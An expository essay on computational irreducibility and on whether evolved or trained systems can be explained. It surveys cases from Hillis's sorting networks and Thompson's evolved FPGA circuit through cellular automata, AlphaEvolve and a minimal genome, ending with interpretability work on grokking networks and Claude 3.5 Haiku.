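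A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because it almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Its shortest program is therefore little more than the record and an instruction to print it.

Zwirn and Delahaye mention a string that is thought to be deep, a table showing which Turing machines on a numbered list halt. For the first thousand machines, the table has a thousand bits, but it can be worked out from the number of machines that halt, which fits into 10 bits. Someone who knows that number can run all the machines side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. This description is much shorter than the table, but using it takes as long as the slowest machine that halts.

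Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by depth, but decided against it because some functions only output 0 or 1, and a single 0 or 1 is never deep, however hard it is to work out which one is right.

Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with small probability. Roughly,

depth of the output ≤ depth of the input + running time of the process

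This is because a quick recipe for the input, followed by a quick process, is a quick recipe for the output. The full proof also has to handle inputs that contain irrelevant information, and it uses slightly different allowances for input and output. The exception for small probabilities is needed because a process that flips coins could by chance print a deep object immediately.

### What slow growth means for a designer

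An evolved program can have a long history and still be shallow, just as the result of a million coin flips is shallow. If the history consists largely of accidents, a description of the program may have to list them, and that list may be as long as the program itself. The evolved EQU program would be deep only if it had a much shorter description that took a long time to run. A replay of the experiment doesn't qualify, because Avida's own code is far longer than the program. A large evolved program could be deep, but this is hard to establish because no algorithm can compute the depth of every object.

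If an evolved program is deep, a designer who starts with a short specification and a short method cannot expect to produce that exact program quickly. The law limits the amount of computation, so a designer might still reach the program by steps very different from evolution's. Under the same law, evolution cannot produce deep programs quickly either.

Designers also start with brains that took billions of years to evolve, centuries of mathematics and, in some cases, language models whose training took an enormous amount of computing. Any of these might be deep, and the law allows a fast process to make one deep thing from another. In the extreme case, copying a program takes only a moment and repeats none of the computation that produced it.

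The designer may also be able to use a shallower program that does the same job. Chess endgame tables, for example, list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. A short program can compute them by working backwards from all the checkmates, but this takes a long time, so the tables may well be deep. A programmer could instead spend a day writing a program that searches forward from the current position using only the rules. It would eventually give the same answers, though it might need years for a single move. This avoids the computation needed to make the tables, but requires much more computation when the program runs.

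If the specification limits running time, every program that meets it may be deep. For example, suppose a program can quickly determine whether any given machine among the first thousand halts. Running it once for each machine produces the halting table. If that table is deep, the slow growth law implies that the program must be nearly as deep. This is true however the program was made, so a designer who starts with shallow materials cannot skip the computation. But probably few of the programs that people actually evolve are like this, and we know that a short handwritten program is enough for EQU.

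### Predicting when a system will adapt

Given enough time, evolution could in principle keep producing ever deeper programs. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2018), Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil asked whether anyone could calculate when the successes of such a process would occur.

In their model, a system moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, in an environment that may also change. The system is adapted at a given moment if a program of limited length can compute the environment from the system's current state. For example, an organism that has to find food on a grid is adapted if a short set of rules, applied to its genetic code, gives the coordinates of the food.

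One can build a system that simulates a Turing machine and matches its environment only once the machine has halted. A method that could always tell whether a system will ever adapt would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Their main theorem is about systems that adapt infinitely often and become more complex as they do so. It depends on several assumptions:

- The complexity of the adapted states keeps reaching new heights and never falls back significantly. This is their "strong open-ended evolution".
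- The measure of complexity rates random strings as simple. The theorem covers three such measures, one of which is a variant of logical depth.
- The rule is deterministic, and the system has infinitely many possible states.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted. Any algorithm that finds only such times will find finitely many of them.

The proof works by contradiction. If a program could list the adapted states in order, that program and the number i would together describe the ith state. For infinitely many values of i, the number i is itself random, meaning it has no shorter description. The corresponding states would each combine a fixed pattern with a random number, which is fairly simple by all three measures. Complexity would therefore repeatedly fall, which cannot happen in strong open-ended evolution.

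This theorem seems to apply to fewer systems than one might expect. If a computer can calculate both the system and its environment, someone could run the system and, for each state, give every program within the length limit more and more time to run. They would list the state once one of those programs computed the environment. Every adapted state would eventually be listed, so if there were infinitely many, this method would find infinitely many. The theorem rules this out, so no such system can show strong open-ended evolution.

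Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give only one example, a version of Chaitin's metabiology that no computer can run. So for evolution on an ordinary computer, their result is better understood as a limit on how steadily complexity can grow. It does not show that evolution can find adapted programs that designers cannot. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for Bennett's own measure of depth, but they have not proved this, and they note that Bennett's algorithm for generating deep strings may be a counterexample.

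### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argued that irreducibility explains both why training works and why its products are so hard to understand. He based this on systems much simpler than neural networks. In what he calls a rule array, each cell can follow a different rule at each step. In one set of experiments, each cell followed either rule 4 or rule 146. He started each run from a single black cell, and the goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. Each mutation switched the rule at one place in the array, and he kept it unless it took the pattern further from the goal.

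This simple procedure reached the goal easily. It also worked when the rules were just the logical operations "and" and "exclusive or", each with two inputs. One such run, with a target of 30 steps, had 1,705 mutations, 780 of which contributed to the final array.

Wolfram then trained arrays to compute a simple numerical function. The positions of black cells in the first and last rows represented the input and the answer, respectively. After 50,000 mutations, one array came close to reproducing the function. Always choosing the best mutation worked much less well, and from almost any starting point the array soon got stuck. Random mutations usually succeeded. Wolfram thinks this is because irreducible behaviour is so varied that there is nearly always some way forward.

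He could not identify a mechanism in most of the finished arrays, which seemed simply to "happen to work". He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks that fit together. The wall's pattern then has no deeper explanation than the shapes of the stones. He concludes that people cannot expect a general explanation of how trained systems work, and that requiring them to be understandable would take away much of the systems' power.

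He makes one important exception. Every irreducible system, he argues, contains "pockets" of reducibility, which are features that someone can predict without following every step. Scientific laws describe such pockets. What he doubts is that the pockets in a trained system will tell people what they want to know about how it processes information. (Attempts to explain real neural networks are a more direct test of this.)

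### Do the arrays need to be irreducible?

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that blind mutation can find solutions that are hard to understand, but weaker evidence that these solutions are irreducible. He says only that we can expect them to be, and doesn't prove it. Looking complicated doesn't make a solution irreducible, because rule 90 also produces random-looking rows from a random start, and its shortcut still works.

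A single array also has a fixed size and a limited number of inputs, so Zwirn and Delahaye's definition does not apply to it. For example, one of his arrays computes a function of three binary inputs. A table with eight rows gives the same outputs without tracing what happens inside the array.

Wolfram's own examples also show that designers can often do these tasks in a simpler way. He got a pattern to survive for exactly 50 steps by placing a single instance of one rule in an array of the other. For functions with a few inputs, he wrote each function as a formula and laid it out as an array, which made it easy to see how the array worked. These designed arrays were considerably larger than the evolved ones, and he notes that the same is true of sorting networks. If the specification limits the size, an understandable solution may not fit.

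In another experiment, described in *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested whether training can discover shortcuts. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network saw the first part of each pattern and had to predict the rest. Its predictions were usually right where the behaviour was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. This fits his view that training finds pockets of reducibility and fails elsewhere. But failing to find a shortcut does not show that none exists, and Wolfram acknowledges that further training might have produced more sudden improvements.

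### Predicting the large-scale behaviour

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked what happens if people stop trying to predict every cell. They used coarse-graining, which replaces each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell that keeps only some of the information. The aim is to find a rule for these larger cells so that simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule always gives the same result as running the original automaton and simplifying afterwards.

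Rule 146, which Wolfram used in his arrays, gives a small example. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. We can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "full" if it contains 111. Three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row on the step before, which require seven a step earlier, which require nine. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. The large-scale rule is therefore simple. Every run of full blocks loses one block at each end every three steps, so anyone can calculate when it will disappear.

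Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of automata in all four of Wolfram's behavioural classes, including the two complex ones. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 turned into a much simpler, predictable system, even though rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that complex physical systems can be predictable at some level of description, because in practice people want only coarse-grained information.

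This is compatible with Wolfram's claim about pockets, but it makes the pockets look more useful than he suggests. Still, a coarse-grained automaton may be irreducible too, and its predictions may leave out what matters. If rule 146 starts from a random row, only about one block in eight is full, and soon almost none are. The large-scale rule then correctly predicts row after row of blocks that are not full, while the cells inside them keep changing in a complicated way. A designer can use the large-scale rule to find out how long the solid regions last, but not to find the state of a particular cell.

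## What happened when people took evolved systems apart?

Danny Hillis evolved programs that sorted numbers. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, part of a Web of Stories video interview from October 2016, he said they were much more efficient than anything he could have written himself. He could read every line of them but couldn't explain why they worked, and he thought there might be no explanation to find. People understand things by arranging them into causes and effects, and some systems may be too complicated for that. He compared his programs to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred nerve cells and how they connect, but Hillis said they still can't explain how its nervous system works.

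This recollection is weak evidence because Hillis didn't show a program or say how long he had tried to understand one, and he compared the programs only with his own work. Elsewhere in the interview, he says the programs got much better once he evolved the test cases too. He published an experiment of that kind, so these may be the same programs, but he doesn't say in the paper whether anyone could understand the results.

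### Hillis's published sorting network

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, searched for short sorting networks for sixteen numbers. Bose and Nelson had found one with 65 comparators in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found one with 60.

Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the best network had 65 comparators. The populations tended to settle on a fairly good network and stay there. Most of the test inputs also became too easy to separate good networks from better ones, so he evolved the tests too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, and it scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Whenever a flawed kind of network became common, tests that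 exposed the flaw spread. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

The search also had a head start. Most of the shortest networks known at the time began with the same 32 comparators, and Hillis put these into every member of the starting population. Their purpose is clear in Green's network if the wires are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary. The comparators first compare every pair of wires whose numbers differ only in the last digit, then every pair that differ only in the second-last digit, and so on for all four digits. Afterwards, if wire B's number has a 1 everywhere that wire A's does, A never holds a larger value than B. (The first four comparators of the four-input network do the same thing on a smaller scale.) This reduces the number of possible arrangements of zeros and ones from 65,536 to 168.

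If the evolved network kept this opening, only its last 29 comparators need explaining. A patient person could trace the 168 arrangements through them in fewer than 5,000 comparisons and so prove that the network sorts. But the proof would be a list of cases, and it wouldn't help anyone build a network for seventeen numbers. Hillis may have felt the lack of a more general explanation when he said he couldn't tell a story about his programs.

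### Thompson's tone discriminator

Unlike a sorting network, whose list of comparators determines everything it does, a circuit on a real chip can behave in ways its digital description doesn't determine. Thompson (1997) evolved such a circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 × 64 simple cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by writing to a memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which a digital designer would consider completely described by 1,800 bits.

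The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. He had tried scoring only whether the output counted as a logical 1 or 0, but evolution made no progress. The best configuration passed unchanged to the next generation, and the others came from recombining good ones, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At first the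 best circuit produced 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. A program froze randomly chosen cells at a constant value and undid the change whenever performance suffered. He checked some cells by eye, because freezing any one of them did too little damage for the program to detect. That left 32 cells he could not freeze without hurting performance. Some had no path of wires through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of these badly damaged performance even though its own output went nowhere, but two working connections did pass through the cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic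 coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but it made some errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the fittest circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit did worse on another chip of the same model.

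These results complicate the argument that anyone with a copy of a program can reproduce it, which assumes that the text determines the behaviour. Thompson's 1,800 bits produce a worse circuit when copied onto a new chip.

### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, complained that test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips. Measuring a signal inside this circuit also sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working.

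They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, even though the circuit breaks the rules that normally make this safe. Viewed this way, the circuit has three parts. Whenever the input is high, every feedback loop in the first two parts is broken, and their gates settle into fixed states within 20 nanoseconds. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady. The output changes only when the input falls, and it reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds. That value depends on how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one.

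The circuit therefore responds to the length of a pulse, even though nothing seems to happen inside the circuit during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They built a detector for very brief signals out of two cells and found none in the feedback loops. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They also went back through the evolutionary record to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond.

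Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it. They explained most of the rest. When the input falls, the first part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted, and the other two parts turn this small difference into a steady output. The disconnected cells lie beside or on the signal paths between the parts, and freezing them changes the delays.

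Even this partial explanation made it possible to judge whether Thompson's circuit, which evolution had tested for only a few seconds at a time, might fail after a month. The circuit returns to the same fixed logical state each time its input goes high, so problems that build up slowly are very unlikely.

### Cellular automata that count by collision

Cellular automata are easier to study, because a rule table determines everything they do. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998) evolved rules for a ring of 149 cells, each black or white. The cells should all end up the colour that most of them were at the start. This is hard because each cell's next colour can depend only on its own colour and those of the three cells on either side. If every cell takes the majority colour of those seven, the method fails completely,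 because black and white regions form and then never change. No rule based on only seven cells can be right for every starting pattern on rings of every size.

A rule specifies a colour for each of the 128 patterns that seven cells can form, so there are 2^128 possible rules. Crutchfield and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm 300 times, with 100 rules in each population. In 11 runs, the best rule gave the same answer almost every time. In 280, it gave one answer by default and the other if the row contained a large enough block of the opposite colour. The remaining 9 runs produced more sophisticated rules, and the best rule the researchers describe was right for 77.5 per cent of random starting rows.

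Crutchfield and colleagues studied this rule by watching what it does on the ring, because its 128 entries do not show how it works. After a few steps, the cells form regions that are all black, all white, or a black-and-white checkerboard. They called the boundaries between these regions "particles" and measured how fast each kind moves and what happens when two of them meet.

Suppose the ring has settled into one region of 80 black cells and one of 69 white cells. Reading from left to right, the boundary where black gives way to white stays still. At the boundary where white gives way to black, a checkerboard forms and spreads into both regions at one cell per step. After 69 steps the white region is gone, and 11 black cells are left. One edge of the black region then advances into the checkerboard at three cells per step, while the checkerboard keeps advancing into the other edge at one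 cell per step. The black region therefore grows by two cells per step and fills the ring at step 138. The colour that starts with the larger region fills the ring, although no cell does any counting.

To test this explanation, Crutchfield and colleagues worked with Wim Hordijk on a model that contains only the particles, their speeds, the results of their collisions and how often each kind appears. They used it to predict the accuracy of six rules from the best rule's line of descent:

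| Generation | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The largest error, for generation 18, came from a long-lived pattern that the model left out. The particles also explain mistakes made by the evolved rules. In another rule, stripes replace the checkerboard, and their edges close in on the two colours at different speeds, so a white region can survive while a black one nearly twice its length disappears.

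The checkerboard first appeared in generation 8 of the rule's evolution, where it did nothing useful. When Crutchfield and colleagues changed the rule to stop the checkerboard from spreading, the score stayed the same. The checkerboard had become useful by generation 17, when the same kind of change lowered the rule's accuracy from 59.5 to 54 per cent.

This is about as complete as explanations of evolved systems get. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had already designed a rule with very similar behaviour while studying reliable computation. Later searches found rules that gave the correct answer up to 86.3 per cent of the time on rings of 149 cells, but the best of these form more complicated regions.

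### Knockouts and family trees

Biologists often study a gene by disabling it and seeing what the organism can no longer do. Lenski and colleagues mapped the first EQU program the same way. As The Panda's Thumb explains, disabling an instruction in Avida means replacing it with one that does nothing.

A map like this shows where a function is, but not how it works. It also misses any instruction with a backup. The second problem is easy to fix in software, because a program of 60 instructions has only 1,770 pairs and a computer can test them all.

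An evolved program's ancestry also helps analysts work out how it functions. Lenski and colleagues found that the first programs to perform complex functions differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, though many earlier mutations were also crucial. An analyst can therefore compare two nearly identical programs, one with the function and one without it. The comparison doesn't always succeed, as Thompson and Layzell found when they tried the same approach.

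John Koza worked out how one of his evolved formulas decided which of two intertwined spirals a point lay on, as Kevin Kelly recounts in *Out of Control*. Koza started with 10,000 random formulas. The winner sorted about 200 points perfectly, but it filled a paragraph with nested sines and comparisons that Kelly called incomprehensible. Koza eventually understood it by tracing its ancestors. He had not rewarded short formulas, and Kelly notes that a person could solve the problem in one line. If the spirals widen at a constant rate, for example, the sign of cos(r/a − θ) is enough, where r is a point's distance from the centre, θ is its angle, and a sets how quickly the spirals widen.

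### Four instructions from a superoptimizer

Some programs found by search look baffling but take only a few minutes to explain. In 1987 Alexia Massalin described the Superoptimizer, which tries every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that behaves like a given program. It uses exhaustive search rather than evolution, but like evolution it produces programs in which no step was chosen for a reason.

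One of Massalin's examples was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. A compiler of the time produced nine instructions, and a clever programmer could manage with six. The Superoptimizer found four, with no comparisons or jumps. They use a single bit called the carry, which the processor sets when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow. If x is the input and d is a second register, the program is:

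1. Add x to itself.
2. Subtract d and the carry from d.
3. Replace x with 0 minus x minus the carry.
4. Add d and the carry to d.

The answer ends up in d. The processor stores numbers so that every negative number begins with a 1, which the first instruction pushes into the carry. The second leaves d at minus the carry, whatever d held before. The third has to borrow unless the original input was zero, and the fourth doubles d and adds the new carry:

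| Input | Carry after step 1 | d after step 2 | Carry after step 3 | Final d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

These three cases prove that the program is correct for every input. Someone who understands the trick can then use it on purpose. In 1992 Torbjörn Granlund and Richard Kenner used a similar search to find short sequences without jumps, and built them into the GNU C compiler. The people who later worked on that compiler had a reason for steps that a search had found by testing. Taking a program apart can therefore change whether it is intentionally irreducible for a particular designer.

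### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is harder to understand. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method at two levels gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48.

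Forty-eight multiplications was a record for only one version of the problem. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 in 1970, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true for ordinary numbers but not when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method works in both cases, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger and larger matrices. However, it needs complex numbers even when the entries are whole numbers.

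Checking the method is routine. There are 256 possible products of an entry from the first matrix and an entry from the second, and each of the 16 entries in the answer must contain the right ones. Multiplying everything out therefore gives 4,096 coefficients to check, of which 64 must be 1 and the rest 0.

A month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers by turning the method into an equivalent one. To multiply A and B, one can choose invertible matrices P, Q and R and multiply PAQ⁻¹ by QBR⁻¹. The Q's cancel, leaving P(AB)R⁻¹, and undoing P and R gives AB. If P, Q and R have fixed numbers as entries, the method still needs only 48 multiplications of entries. The three found matrices that left only rational coefficients.

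They started from AlphaEvolve's method and improved it, but did not derive it from the specification. They explained how different methods with 48 multiplications are related, but not why 48 are enough. Strassen published his method in 1969, and it seemed just as unmotivated to many people who learned it. In 2017 Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived it from the symmetry of three vectors that point to the corners of a triangle.

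### A cell with 473 genes

Genomes are a much harder test, because they have been evolving for billions of years and nobody recorded the changes. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues described a bacterium with the smallest genome they could make that still let it grow in the laboratory. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which already has a small genome, and cut its genes from about 900 to 473.

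They first tried to design the genome from what biologists knew about its genes and some data from experiments that disrupted genes at random. The design failed. They built it in eight segments and tested each one with the other seven-eighths of the original genome, and only one segment produced living cells.

Better disruption experiments showed that one problem was genes that were not strictly essential but without which cells grew very slowly. Another problem was redundancy. If either of two genes can do an essential job, each seems dispensable when disrupted alone, but removing both kills the cell. In a later design, all eight segments worked individually but failed when combined. The finished genome took three rounds of designing, building and testing.

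Hutchison and colleagues did not know the function of 149 of the 473 genes. They had no idea what 65 of these did, and knew only something general about the other 84, such as that the gene's protein moves an unidentified substance across the cell membrane. In 2019 Marian Breuer and colleagues reconstructed the metabolism of a slightly larger version with 493 genes and counted only about 90 whose function was still unclear.

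The larger version exists because the smallest cells grew into irregular shapes. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues reported that putting back 19 genes fixed this, and that seven of the 19 were needed together. Two of the seven were known cell-division genes. Of the other five, one made an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance, and four made membrane proteins with unknown functions. So the researchers repaired the cell's shape without knowing how most of the repair worked.

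Deleting genes is also a limited test of understanding, because it shows only that someone knows which parts a cell can live without. Someone who understood the genome well could write it differently.

### Rewriting a virus to make it easier to understand

In 2005 Leon Chan, Sriram Kosuri and Drew Endy tried this with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. Some genes in its 39,937-letter genome overlap, so the same letters encode the end of one protein and the start of another. Signals that control one gene can also lie inside a neighbouring gene. Changing one element can therefore damage another.

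Chan and colleagues borrowed the idea of refactoring from software engineering, where it means reorganising a program without changing what it does. They replaced the first 11,515 letters of the virus's genome with 12,179 letters of their own, in which the main elements no longer overlapped and could be changed separately. They hypothesised that the overlaps were not essential and that biologists' descriptions of the elements were good enough to build from. The rewritten virus could still infect bacteria and reproduce.

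The engineered version reproduced more slowly than the original, however. In 2012 Rachael Springman, James Bull and colleagues reported that when they let it evolve in the laboratory, it regained much of the lost fitness, and some, but not all, of the engineered layout disappeared in the process.

The slower growth means that either the overlaps were useful or the new DNA disturbed something nobody had described. Either way, the more understandable version performed worse. Wolfram's rule arrays showed a similar trade-off, since the ones he designed to be easy to follow were much larger than the evolved ones.

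### Why some systems were easier to explain

Size is a poor guide to how hard an evolved system is to explain, at least when the system is small. No one has yet explained the timing of Thompson's circuit, which has only 32 working cells, but people can predict how often the density rule, with its 128 entries, will be wrong. Size matters more when parts have to be tested in combination. The minimal cell has 111,628 pairs of genes, and testing a pair means growing bacteria instead of running a program for a fraction of a second.

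Among the small systems, physical side effects made the biggest difference to how hard they were to analyze. Someone studying a cellular automaton can stop it, change one entry in its rule table and run it again, knowing that nothing outside the table matters. Thompson and Layzell could not assume this about the circuit they studied, and measuring it sometimes disturbed it.

Designers have some control over this. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would score badly. He wasn't certain this would work. A circuit that evolved this way would probably also be easier to explain, because it could use only effects that all the chips share. But it might need more cells, since Thompson attributed his circuit's small size to evolution being free to use any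 physical behavior of the silicon.

Reusing parts makes a system harder to explain because describing a part means considering every function it serves. The overlapping genes of T7 are an extreme case. In the first Avida program to perform EQU, most of the instructions needed for EQU also serve other functions. The density rule reuses parts too, since the same table entries help create several kinds of particle. But each kind of particle behaves the same way wherever it appears, and Crutchfield and colleagues could explain the rule once they described it in terms of particles.

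They also had to adapt a theoretical framework to find that description, which is far more work than most evolved systems receive. Sekanina argued that evolved systems cannot count as computing mechanisms because such explanations are generally missing. The density rule is a counterexample, unless it became a computing mechanism only when somebody explained it. For Hillis's sorting programs, we have only his statement that he couldn't explain them. He may have been right that no explanation exists, but he does not describe an attempt comparable to those that succeeded on other systems.

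## Can a trained neural network be turned back into a design?

Far more people have tried to explain trained neural networks than ever looked at Hillis's sorting programs. People choose a network's structure (how many units it has and how they connect) and its objective, which is usually to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Nobody chooses the weights. Training works out which way each weight should move to reduce the loss, moves them all slightly, and repeats this many times. Each step therefore has a reason, unlike a blind mutation, but this doesn't explain why a finished weight is 0.3 and not −2.

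*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to living organisms, because in both cases a simple process produces intricate mechanisms. The evolved EQU program had a handwritten alternative, but nobody has a handwritten program that could replace a large language model, so people who want to understand how such a model works have to reverse-engineer the trained network.

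### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success is with a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Adding modulo 113 means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping only the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A programmer can do this in one line of code, while the network has roughly 225,000 weights.

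The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights to learn its method and found sine and cosine waves. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle.

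1. The first layer turns a into the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine the two points, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
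4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total.

One circle would be enough only if the arithmetic were exact, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With five circles that count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, so small errors no longer matter.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k, and the other 79 fit it less well. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Erasing everything in the output except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the part they had not explained was mostly noise. Erasing any one of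 the five made the network perform much worse.

The explanation also accounts for the jump in accuracy on the unseen pairs. The circular method formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while this accuracy hardly changed. The training penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gets all the way from a trained network back to a design. The network is simple enough for a person to work out formulas for weights that solve the problem. Someone who knows the formulas can choose every weight for a reason and skip the training. A network of this kind is therefore not intentionally irreducible for that person, even though training produced its method first.

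### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can learn different methods for addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. The Clock needs to multiply numbers together, which a transformer can do using attention, the part that sets how much it draws on each input. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network learned a different method.

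The second method, which they call the Pizza, also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Both sums are 4 modulo 12. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

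The Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs with one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the single-circle outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

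Some of the networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated methods without circles. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued, however, that the different solutions share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Both views could be right, because two programs can follow the same plan but carry it out differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) described how training arrives at these algorithms as an open question.

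The Clock and the Pizza are older results, and they come from tiny networks that learned a task with a neat mathematical solution. Language models are harder to explain because they are much larger and their task has no such solution.

### Tracing a thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons explains little. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore studied a stand-in for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they replaced the neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept that people recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influence which others. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

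One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The stand-in does not match the original exactly, so each graph accounts for the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. In poems, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme word about half the time. In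 the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the features may not have captured the plan.

The estimate is informal, and the researchers selected successes to publish. But Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, describes replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, so the method does not depend on one laboratory. When Anthropic released its tools, it repeated its chief executive's view that our understanding of how AI works internally lags far behind what it can do.

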